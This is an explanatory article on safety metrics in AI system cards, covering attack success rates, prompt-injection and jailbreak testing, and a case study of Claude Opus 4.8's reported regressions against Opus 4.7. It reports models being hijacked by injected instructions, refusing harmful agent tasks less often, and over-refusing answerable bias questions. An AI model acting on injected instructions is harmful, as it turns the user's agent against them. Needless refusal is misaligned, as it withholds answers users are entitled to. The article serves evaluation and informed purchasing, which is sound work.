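# Safety metrics and reported regressions in AI system cards, and how buyers can use them

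## What a system card reports and how attacks on AI models are measured

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the developer ran before release, the risks the tests found, and the safeguards the developer put in place. Many cards also include figures on how often attacks (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) succeed, and some show whether the model resists attacks less well than the model it replaces. A company deciding whether to let a model read its email or edit its code often can't find these figures anywhere else.

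### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the much shorter model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that released machine-learning models come with a record of one to two pages. Most of the group worked at Google, and the paper is often dated 2019 because they presented it at a conference that January. They pointed out that electronic components had long come with datasheets, while people choosing a machine-learning model had very little information. Their card has nine headings, running from basic details and intended use through test data and results to caveats. They worried mainly about models that work well on average but badly for some groups of people, and their two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Their intended readers included organisations deciding whether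 to adopt a technology.

None of the nine headings covers attacks, which was reasonable in 2018 because a smile detector does not browse the web or follow instructions in an email.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the next step under the name "System-Level Transparency". The argument is that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product, so a card about the model alone leaves out the filters, tools and interface that determine what happens in practice. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed the field, companies used different names for their documents: OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google published model cards, and Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Meta also published system cards, but these mostly explained how Facebook and Instagram rank content. There was no standard format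 either, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues expected to confuse anyone comparing products.

Despite their name, Anthropic's system cards focus on the model's capabilities and default behaviour, as the company explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. That card runs to more than 240 pages, about nine of them on prompt injection. Most of its figures on harmful requests describe the model without the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products.

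### Who writes the card, and when

The developer writes the system card and publishes it around the day of release. Anthropic issues one with each major model and acknowledges that it ran most of the tests in-house, though outside testers contributed some results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it announced the release. It changed the card on three dates that month, once to correct health scores after finding a misconfigured test, so it helps to note the date of the copy one is reading. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", while a separate web page carries updates.

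Outsiders check relatively little of this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), third-party evaluation has largely meant testing a model through its external interface before deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators who get non-public information mostly study biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception-related risks. That list does not include attacks on a customer's email agent. The most visible exception is Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems and whose tests appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards.

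*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected roughly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Most of the results concern capabilities, so the percentages may not carry over to attack tests, but attack tests are unlikely to be much better documented.

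Self-reported figures can be honest and useful, and a developer that publishes a bad result about its own product deserves some credence. But the developer also chooses the test, the attacker and the settings, and no common rules constrain those choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document on evaluations, excluded both adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results from its scope.

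### The safety measures a buyer will meet

Five kinds of measure are common. In the table, an "agent" is a model that can act as well as answer, for example by opening web pages, running code or sending messages.

| Measure | What the developer tests | What it tells a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Plain requests for harmful help, with no trick attached | Whether a user can get harmful help just by asking |
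| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests on sensitive subjects | How often the model will turn away ordinary work |
| Jailbreak resistance | Harmful requests wrapped in a trick or pressed over several messages | Whether a determined user can get past the refusals |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in pages, emails or files that an agent reads | Whether an outsider can turn the buyer's own agent against it |
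| Malicious use of agents | Harmful tasks for a model that has tools | Whether someone with access can put the agent to harmful work |

The refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on benign ones are only meaningful together, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on refusal but is useless. Anthropic therefore tests harmful and benign requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages and reports both rates.

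Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user wants something the model is trained to refuse, and the likely harm is to third parties or the buyer's reputation. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker is someone else, such as the author of a web page the model reads. As Anthropic points out, these attacks scale because one instruction planted on a public page can reach every agent that reads it, and the damage is worst when the agent can both see private data and act. For a company deploying agents on its own documents, prompt injection is probably the measure to read first. OpenAI also reports "direct" prompt injection, a user's attempt to override the application developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

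### Attack success rate and robustness score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better. A robustness score is the share that fail, on a scale from 0 to 1, so higher is better. On the same test, the two add up to 1.

In a hypothetical test of 400 attacks, 30 succeed against the old model, so its ASR is 30 ÷ 400 = 7.5% and its robustness score is 1 − 0.075 = 0.925. Against the new model, 50 succeed, so its ASR is 12.5% and its robustness score is 0.875. Successful attacks have risen by two thirds, but the drop in the robustness score may look minor. The effect is stronger near the top of the scale, where a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 means that twice as many attacks succeed. Converting all scores to ASR before comparing them is an easy way to avoid this problem.

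The conversion works only if both figures count the same thing. OpenAI reports a robustness score called "defender success rate", but uses the term in two ways within one card. For prompt injection, it averages over single queries, so one minus the score is the attack success rate per attempt. For jailbreaks spread over several messages, it gives the attacker n attempts and credits the model only if it withstands all of them, so one minus the score is the chance of at least one success in n attempts.

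### Five choices that change the figure

One table in Anthropic's system card lists attack success rates (ASRs) of 62.8% and 0.5% for the same model with the same reasoning setting. Both are correct. The 62.8% figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded against the model without safeguards. The 0.5% figure is the share of individual attempts that succeeded with safeguards on. A published ASR means little unless the reader knows how the tester settled at least the following five matters.

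Surface is the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a browser, a coding tool, a desktop or a set of connected applications. Hostile text reaches the model by a different route on each surface, and the harmful actions available to the model also differ, so results from one surface do not reliably transfer to another. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well than its predecessor when operating a desktop, but better when using a browser. Buyers need the results for the surface they will use, which some system cards do not report.

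The number of attempts has the largest effect. If an attack has probability p of working on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten tries, 63% for a hundred, and 87% for two hundred. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes US government tests in which the average success rate of attacks on an agent rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated them.

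Researchers sometimes compare attack success rates that are based on different numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a paper that had reported one jailbreak method as far better than another, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses for each harmful request and needed only one success among them, while the other had drawn a single response. They also sent harmful requests, without any jailbreak technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random, and at least one try worked for 83% of the requests. The best technique in an earlier comparison on the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge of success.

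The formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's success. It assumes a fixed p, so it gives too low a figure for a capable attacker who learns from failures and does better on later tries. It also applies to one scenario at a time, so it can give too high a figure when used with an average across scenarios. Suppose the average success rate per attempt is 1%. If every scenario has a 1% chance, 200 tries break about 87% of them. If one scenario in a hundred breaks on every try and the rest never do, 200 tries still break only 1%. Buyers therefore can't calculate the 200-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate, and a card that reports only the one-attempt rate doesn't tell them how the model holds up against a persistent attacker.

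Attack tests also differ in whether the attacker adapts. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker, human or program, watches what the model does and changes its approach. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, and NIST makes a similar case for competitions in which people attack live models. Static tests can also skew comparisons between old and new models. The prompts in OpenAI's static jailbreak test came from attacking programs that the company had instructed to break its earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models do badly on it as a result. Anthropic's browser attacks have the same bias, since its red team developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 and then replayed them on the other models. When attacks target the predecessor's particular weaknesses, the newer model has an advantage, so some of any improvement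 is an artefact of the test.

Safeguards are protections around the model, such as detectors that scan for injected instructions. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, while Gray Swan's prompt-injection test in the same card used a version with safeguards enabled. Anthropic more helpfully gives separate columns for the two conditions in several tests. The figure with safeguards is relevant only to buyers who will have them, and Anthropic cautions that where its protections operate depends on the model, the tool and the application. For a company building its own agent on the programming interface, the column without safeguards is the relevant one unless the vendor confirms otherwise. Comparisons across vendors are even less reliable. In a one-week contest that Anthropic held with Gray Swan, the Claude models ran without their extra protections, while the rival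 models ran in their normal production set-up, which may have included some.

The last setting is reasoning mode, which Anthropic calls thinking, where the model works through a problem in text before it acts. In Anthropic's coding test, every model in the table was harder to attack with reasoning on, but in the browser test Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to attack. Many buyers turn reasoning down because it adds time and expense, so the test has to use the same reasoning setting as the buyer.

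### Share of attempts and share of scenarios

A scenario is one set-up with one goal for the attacker, such as an invoice email meant to make an agent forward the inbox. Testers usually attack each scenario several times and can then count either successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the published figure is often the share of goals that the attacker reached with at least one attack. The two counts can rank models differently. In this invented test, the attacker tries each of five scenarios ten times.

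| Scenario | Successes against model A | Successes against model B |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Web page | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Code file | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Calendar invitation | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Shared document | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 20% | 8% |
| Share of scenarios broken at least once | 20% | 80% |

Model B looks more than twice as safe as model A when counted by attempts, but four times worse when counted by scenarios. Which count to use depends on the attacker a buyer expects. The count by attempts roughly fits an attacker who gets a single try or risks detection with each one, while the count by scenarios roughly fits one who can plant text on a thousand pages and wait. The table also suggests that a buyer could limit model A's risk by keeping it away from email, but that no similar restriction would obviously contain model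 B's weakness.

### What counts as a regression

A new model shows a regression when it does worse than its predecessor on the same test, with the same attacker and settings, by more than chance would explain. The settings include all the choices above, including the number of attempts.

A lower score in this year's card than in last year's does not by itself prove that the model changed, because developers keep changing their tests. For the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic trained a stronger attacking program for its coding test and told readers not to compare the results with those in earlier cards. It also replaced the model that grades answers to harmful requests with a stricter one, which also changed older models' scores. OpenAI has dropped some tests because recent models all score near the top, and it gives a similar warning about old cards. The comparison to use is between two rows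 of the same table. Even then, OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so the predecessor in the table may differ slightly from the model the buyer has been using.

The gap also has to exceed the margin of error. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ independent attacks, the 95% margin on the difference is usually estimated as 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). Suppose 12 of 300 attacks succeed against the old model and 18 of 300 against the new one. The success rate rises from 4% to 6%, a relative increase of 50%. But the margin on that 2-point difference is about 3.5 points, so the two models may well be equally robust. With 120 and 180 successes out of 3,000 attacks each, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points, and the same 2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

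Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent attacks, so the true margin of error is usually wider than this formula gives. The problem is worst when there are few scenarios. One of Anthropic's tests has 14 cases, so its figure for 200 attempts can only change in steps of 7.1 percentage points, and one apparent rise came from a single successful attempt out of 200 in one case. The prompt-injection tables in that card give no margins of error, so the reader has to estimate them. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its static jailbreak test and dismisses one lower score, on hateful content in images, as not statistically significant. In its *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation, NIST warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

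A judge, often another AI model, decides whether each attack succeeded, and its mistakes may fall unevenly on the two models being compared. Running more attacks does not correct this bias. The measured success rate equals the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if, for example, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures for one system, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the other. The difference would look like a large regression even though the true rates are equal. They also cite a real case in which two different judges frequently mistook an older Claude model's distinctive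 safe way of answering for harmful compliance. The problem is smaller when success can be checked directly in the environment, such as whether an email was sent. Anthropic used a program to make this kind of check in its browser test.

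## Claude Opus 4.8, a model reported as easier to attack than its predecessor

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was in some ways easier to attack than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. In the executive summary, the company calls Opus 4.8 "somewhat less robust" in several agentic contexts, including prompt injection, but adds that "the application of our safeguards closes the gap between the models in practice". However, the results, more than seventy pages later, show that the gap remains on two of the three surfaces that Anthropic tested with safeguards.

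### Do the safeguards close the gap?

A fair comparison includes safeguards for both models, because customers upgrading within Anthropic's own products already had them with Opus 4.7. These safeguards are mostly probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. The table below compares the two models with safeguards and thinking turned on.

| Surface | Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
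|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Attempts that succeed | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Coding | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 25% (10 of 40) | 37.5% (15 of 40) |
| Computer use | Attempts that succeed | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Computer use | Cases broken within 200 attempts | 14.29% (2 of 14) | 57.1% (8 of 14) |
| Browser | Attempts that succeed | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Browser | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 12.4% (about 16 of 129) | 3.9% (about 5 of 129) |

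In coding, an attack attempt against Opus 4.8 was almost five times as likely to succeed as one against Opus 4.7. In computer use, where the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface, it was more than eight times as likely. Anthropic calls the coding result a "slight regression", which is defensible if the change is measured in percentage points but not if it is measured as a ratio.

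In coding without safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7. The probes cut that difference from 4.7 percentage points to 1.7. Across 200 attempts, however, the two models were nearly equal without the probes, with 23 of the 40 scenarios broken for Opus 4.8 and 24 for Opus 4.7. With the probes, the attacker broke 15 for Opus 4.8 and 10 for Opus 4.7. In computer use, the attacker broke six more cases against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7, both with and without safeguards.

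In the browser, Opus 4.8 resists attacks better than Opus 4.7 both with and without safeguards. Without them, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 40.0% against Opus 4.7, so the safeguards did not have to make up for a regression. The comparison also favours Opus 4.8 because it replays attacks developed against Opus 4.7, though it is hard to know how much this matters. The same attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model in the range, so they do work on models other than their original target. But Anthropic cautions that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

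The claim could be read more charitably. Later in the card, Anthropic writes that the safeguards bring the system "in line with Opus 4.7", which could mean that Opus 4.8 with safeguards matches Opus 4.7 without them. This is true for coding, where 2.09% of attempts succeed against the protected Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against the unprotected Opus 4.7, but not for computer use, where the rates are 5.11% and 0.46%. Also, few customers would be moving from an unprotected old model to a protected new one.

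The computer-use result also casts doubt on the idea that safeguards around a model can make up for a weaker model. Turning them on did not reduce the number of broken cases for either Opus model. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had 3 of 14 cases broken both with and without safeguards, so its protection probably came from the model itself. If so, a customer who lets an agent operate a desktop is exposed to most of any decline in the model itself, although the executive summary would lead a buyer to expect the opposite.

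### What 14 test cases can show

Eight broken cases against two may look like thin evidence. Fisher's exact test is a standard check for counts this small. If the two models were equally robust, and ten of the 28 results were breaks, the chance that at least eight of the ten would fall on Opus 4.8 is

[C(14,8) × C(14,2) + C(14,9) × C(14,1) + C(14,10) × C(14,0)] ÷ C(28,10) = 302,302 ÷ 13,123,110 ≈ 0.023,

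where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.046. That is just under the customary threshold of 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not an absurd one.

Even this number is approximate, because the test assumes two separate samples and both models faced the same 14 cases. A paired test would use only the cases on which the models differed, and Anthropic does not list them. If Opus 4.8 also failed both of the cases that Opus 4.7 failed, the models differ on six cases, all in Opus 4.7's favor, and the p-value is 0.031. If they failed no cases in common, the split is eight to two and the p-value is 0.109. With thinking off, the counts are 9 and 5, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.26. For the coding scenarios in the table, the counts are 15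 and 10 out of 40, and the same test gives about 0.33.

The attempt rates draw on much more data, but attempts on the same case may not be independent. Each model faced 2,800 attempts, 200 on each of 14 cases, and about 143 succeeded against Opus 4.8 compared with 17 against Opus 4.7. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 4.5-point difference would be less than one point, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But a single very weak case could account for most of the 143 successes. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.14%, or 200 successes in 2,800, which is the same total that one case would produce if every attempt on it succeeded. Attacks succeeded on seven cases in that condition, so the successes didn't all come from one, but they may still have been very uneven. A list of successes per case would show how they were distributed.

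The better reason to believe the regression is real is that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in all eight comparisons of attempt rates. These cover coding and computer use, each with thinking on or off and safeguards on or off. The comparisons within each surface share scenarios and attackers, so the eight results are not independent, but the two surfaces used different scenarios and different attackers. Anthropic also reported the decline despite an obvious commercial interest in not finding it.

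### Why 200 attempts did not break every scenario

The coding results are also a good check on the formula for repeated attempts. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0703)^200, which is above 99.9999%. Attacks should then have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 23 (57.5%).

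The successful attacks must have been concentrated in some of the scenarios. Forty scenarios with 200 attempts each make 8,000 attempts, and 7.03% of those is about 562 successes. All of them came from 23 scenarios, which averaged roughly 24 successes each, a rate of 12%. The other 17 scenarios had no successes, but they aren't necessarily safe. If each attempt on a scenario had a 1.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty.

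By the same arithmetic, about 187 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, spread over 24 scenarios, or roughly eight in each. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 therefore failed in a similar number of scenarios, but about three times as often. The risk from an attacker who gets only one attempt roughly tripled. But if a company's agent reads public code repositories all day, an attacker can try hundreds of variations, and both unprotected models were highly vulnerable to that, to about the same degree.

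The attacker in this test is Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attacks) and human insight. Shade was trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test. This makes the absolute rates pessimistic, since a real attacker would not get to practise on a customer's own set-up. In its later card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls this threat model "deliberately permissive" and adds that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. But these caveats apply equally to both models, so they do little to explain the difference between them. Shade was also trained against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, not against either of the two compared here. The coding comparison is therefore fairer than the browser one.

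### The live bug bounty

Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a one-week bug bounty that used no replayed attacks. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes by directly attacking Opus 4.8, other Claude models and models from other developers. The bounty covered 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. The organisers hid every model's identity, and each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model. The attack success rate was the share of all submitted attempts that worked.

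In the bounty, Opus 4.8 ranked below Opus 4.7 but above Sonnet 4.6 and every comparable model from another developer. People attacked each model live, so neither Opus model had the advantage of facing attacks tuned for the other. The lower rank is a reason to be careful with Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 in the browser test, although the overall ranking pools three surfaces and doesn't show which one lowered the score. The bounty did not include computer use, the surface with the largest decline, and it can't be used to test the claim about safeguards because the Claude models ran without their probes.

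The models ranked in the same order on an older test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which replays attacks that have worked on several models across 19 tool-use scenarios. After 100 attempts with thinking on, the attacker's chance of success was 9.6% against Opus 4.8, 6.0% against Opus 4.7 and 15.9% against Sonnet 4.6. With thinking off, the gap between the Opus models was wider, with 14.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.8% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic considers the benchmark nearly exhausted and its results noisy at such low rates, and that caution is fair for a gap of a few points on 19 scenarios. But noise would have to skew ART, Shade and the bounty in the same direction to produce this order by accident.

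### Anthropic's defence of the trade-off

Anthropic's main reply to the coding result is that Opus 4.8 offers "a better trade-off between robustness and false positives", where a false positive is harmless content that the system mistakes for an attack. Elsewhere in the card, the company says that Opus 4.8 makes this mistake less often and disrupts legitimate work less.

This is a reasonable goal, because a coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files, such as the set-up steps in a project's documentation, and a model that treats them all as attacks can't do its job. Frequent interruptions may also lead users to approve everything without looking or turn the protection off. A model that is slightly less robust but raises far fewer false alarms could therefore leave its users safer overall.

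But a buyer can't judge the tradeoff from the card, because the section on prompt injection reports how much easier Opus 4.8 is to attack than its predecessor but gives no false-positive rate for either model. The omission matters more because the loss of robustness was not small on every surface. It was largest in computer use, where Anthropic does not mention false positives and only describes Opus 4.8 as a "middle ground" between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

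It is also unclear where the trade-off was made. In coding, the probes reduced broken scenarios from 24 to 10 for Opus 4.7, but only from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8. This pattern could come from a more lenient probe setting or from probes that work less well on the new model's internals. A more lenient setting would be a deliberate choice that Anthropic could reverse without training a new model, while less effective probes would be a defect. A customer with enough purchasing power could ask Anthropic which it was and request the false-positive rates.

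### Other declines in the same card

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 at refusing harmful tasks as well as on prompt injection. Anthropic gives models with desktop tools 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance, producing and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse, and runs each task once with thinking and once without. Opus 4.7 refused in 89.29% of runs (200 of 224) and Opus 4.8 in 81.70% (183 of 224), the lowest rate of the four models in the table. The margin of error on the 7.6-point difference is about 6.5 points by the usual formula, which treats all the runs as independent. If the two runs of each task tend to agree, so that there are effectively only 112 independent results, the margin is about 9 points. The difference is therefore only suggestive evidence of a regression. Anthropic attributes it to Opus 4.8 being more willing to begin a task without examining its purpose,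 and tending to treat the collection of public data as a purely technical job.

Results improved for coding agents. Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 91.15% for Opus 4.7, and it helped with legitimate security work about as often as before. The executive summary mentions the improved refusals but not the worse results for computer use. A company can probably ignore those worse results if its staff use Claude only for coding, but not if it gives them a desktop agent.

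A third agent test measured capability in running simulated influence campaigns. Anthropic used a variant of each model with reduced safety training and scored it against 70 criteria. In a voter-suppression campaign, the Opus 4.8 variant met 73.3% of the criteria, up from 57.1% for the Opus 4.7 variant, mainly because it recovered better from obstacles such as account suspensions. The released models refused these tasks from the start, but the increase in capability makes those refusals more important.

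The fall in accuracy on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) has less to do with attacks but may affect more everyday work. BBQ consists of questions about people of different ages, nationalities, disabilities and so on. Each question comes with a passage, and in half of the test the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. In Anthropic's example of an answerable question, the passage says that a 22-year-old at a book club could not remember some members' names, and the question is who was forgetful. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 81.3% for Opus 4.7 to 72.1% for Opus 4.8.

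About 97% of the wrong answers were "cannot be determined", and the measured bias stayed close to zero. The decline was largest for questions about disability and nationality. Anthropic classes it as excessive caution rather than prejudice, which fits these figures. But a firm that uses the model to extract facts from personnel files or medical letters could still get "cannot be determined" when the answer is on the page. Anthropic ran the test with thinking off and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives the model), so a deployed product may do better.

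In multi-message conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API, compared with 44% for Opus 4.7. Each figure has a 14-point margin of error, so the improvement may not be real. But Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found that Opus 4.8 had become worse in specific ways. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute. It also gave more unconditional or inaccurate assurances about the confidentiality of crisis lines, and was slightly worse at noticing indirect references to self-harm. Its replies were longer, and it more often presented itself as always available.

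Anthropic addressed these problems by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service, to tell the model to keep replies concise, not to speculate about a user's state of mind and not to present itself as always available. With the new prompt, the company found less of each problem, and 78% of responses were appropriate. Customers who build on the programming interface don't get this prompt. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards, so anyone who switched a support chatbot from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had to fix the problems themselves. The executive summary would not have alerted them, since it says that the model generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 on mental health and bias.

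### Why the figures from different cards do not join up

The results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differ sharply, but the two figures alone don't show that coding security collapsed. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade had a success rate of 0% in coding environments, even after 200 attempts, with or without thinking and with or without safeguards. VentureBeat wrote that such an attack on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment "fails every time". Less than four months later, the rate after 200 attempts on Opus 4.8 without safeguards was 57.5%.

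Most of that jump could come from the attacker. By May, the standard version of Shade could not find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version, with Opus 4.6 as one of its targets. The May table has no row for Opus 4.6, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how it would have done against the stronger version. The February result of zero reflected what the attacker could do at the time, and a buyer could not tell how much that attacker could be improved.

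The computer-use test shows this more clearly, because one model was tested on both versions. In Opus 4.5's own card, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded within 200 attempts with thinking on, even without safeguards. Anthropic then had Gray Swan build a stronger attacker, and in the next card the same model with the same thinking setting had an attack success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts.

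The browser test has changed even more often, as the summary below shows.

| Card | Coding attacker | Computer-use attacker | Browser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | First version of Shade reported for coding | First version reported | 100 attempts per environment; another AI model judges success |
| Opus 4.6 | Still 0% success against the new model | Stronger version | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each; a program checks success |
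| Opus 4.8 | Stronger version, 40 scenarios | Same version as for Opus 4.7, 14 cases | 129 new environments; attacks from professional red-teamers |
| Opus 5 | 40 scenarios, attacker trained on earlier models | 14 cases | 129 environments, run inside Anthropic's Cowork product |

Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Neither figure is comparable with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, because the environments, the attacks and the method of judging success are different. Changing the test is good practice, because a test that no longer produces successful attacks can't distinguish a strong model from a slightly stronger one. Keeping the old test would have hidden the regression in Opus 4.8.

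Two figures from different cards can also agree by coincidence. With thinking and safeguards on, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both have a computer-use attack success rate of 57.1% after 200 attempts in their cards. Opus 4.8 may have fallen back to the level of Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had said in February that it would keep using the stronger attacker. But the per-attempt success rates differ, at 9.7% for Opus 4.6 and 5.11% for Opus 4.8, and no table contains both models.

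Joining two cards is defensible only when a model appears in both with identical scores on the same test. Opus 4.8 has the same scores for coding and computer-use attacks in the May card and the July card for Opus 5. But its refusal rate for malicious requests in Claude Code fell from 95.08% to 89.42% after Anthropic updated the evaluation, although the model was the same. That drop is larger than the improvement over Opus 4.7 that the May card reported.

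### Opus 5 and later models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, eight weeks after the Opus 4.8 card. The table compares the three models, using Opus 4.8 to link the cards. The attack figures were measured with thinking and probes on.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts that succeed | 0.43% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Coding: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 10 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
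| Computer use: attempts that succeed | 0.61% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Computer use: cases broken within 200 attempts | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Refusal of malicious computer use | 89.29% | 81.70% | 93.75% |
| Accuracy on answerable bias questions | 81.3% | 72.1% | 81.6% |

Opus 5 no longer showed the decline on these measures. The fall from eight broken computer-use cases to one has a two-sided Fisher p-value of about 0.013, which is stronger evidence than there was for the original regression. Without safeguards, Opus 5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 in computer use, with one broken case each and about half a percent of attempts succeeding. Anthropic does not claim a similar improvement for self-harm conversations, and describes Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing.

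This comparison calls for some caution because the coding attacker had trained on earlier models, which may have helped Opus 5, as it helped Opus 4.6 in February. A live bug bounty would have been the best check, but Anthropic was still setting one up when it published the card. Anthropic also replaced the ART benchmark with a newer one from Gray Swan, which replays 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. On the new benchmark, without safeguards, the attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5.

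The browser result attracted the most attention. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A new safeguard accounts for most of this result. Anthropic ran the test with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions before the model can carry them out. With auto mode on, attackers broke only one scenario against Opus 4.8. Without any safeguards, they broke 11 against Opus 5 with thinking on, compared with 81 against Opus 4.8. Anthropic offers auto mode in some of its products and gives no browser figure for the probes alone, so a customer with only the probes can't tell where between 0 and 11 broken scenarios their risk lies. Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

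The same tables show a possible decline in another product line's resistance to attack. Without safeguards and with thinking on, browser attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview in the May card and 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5, in the July card. Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% in both cards, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the difference. Auto mode reduced the success rate to zero for Mythos 5 as well.

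Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic is slightly more reserved in the system card, where it says the model did similarly or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. So the repair appears to have lasted. But in agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, while helping with legitimate security tasks at the highest. Anthropic also warns in the summary that the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Buyers who mainly worry about misuse by their own users should read those results before relying on the prompt-injection results.

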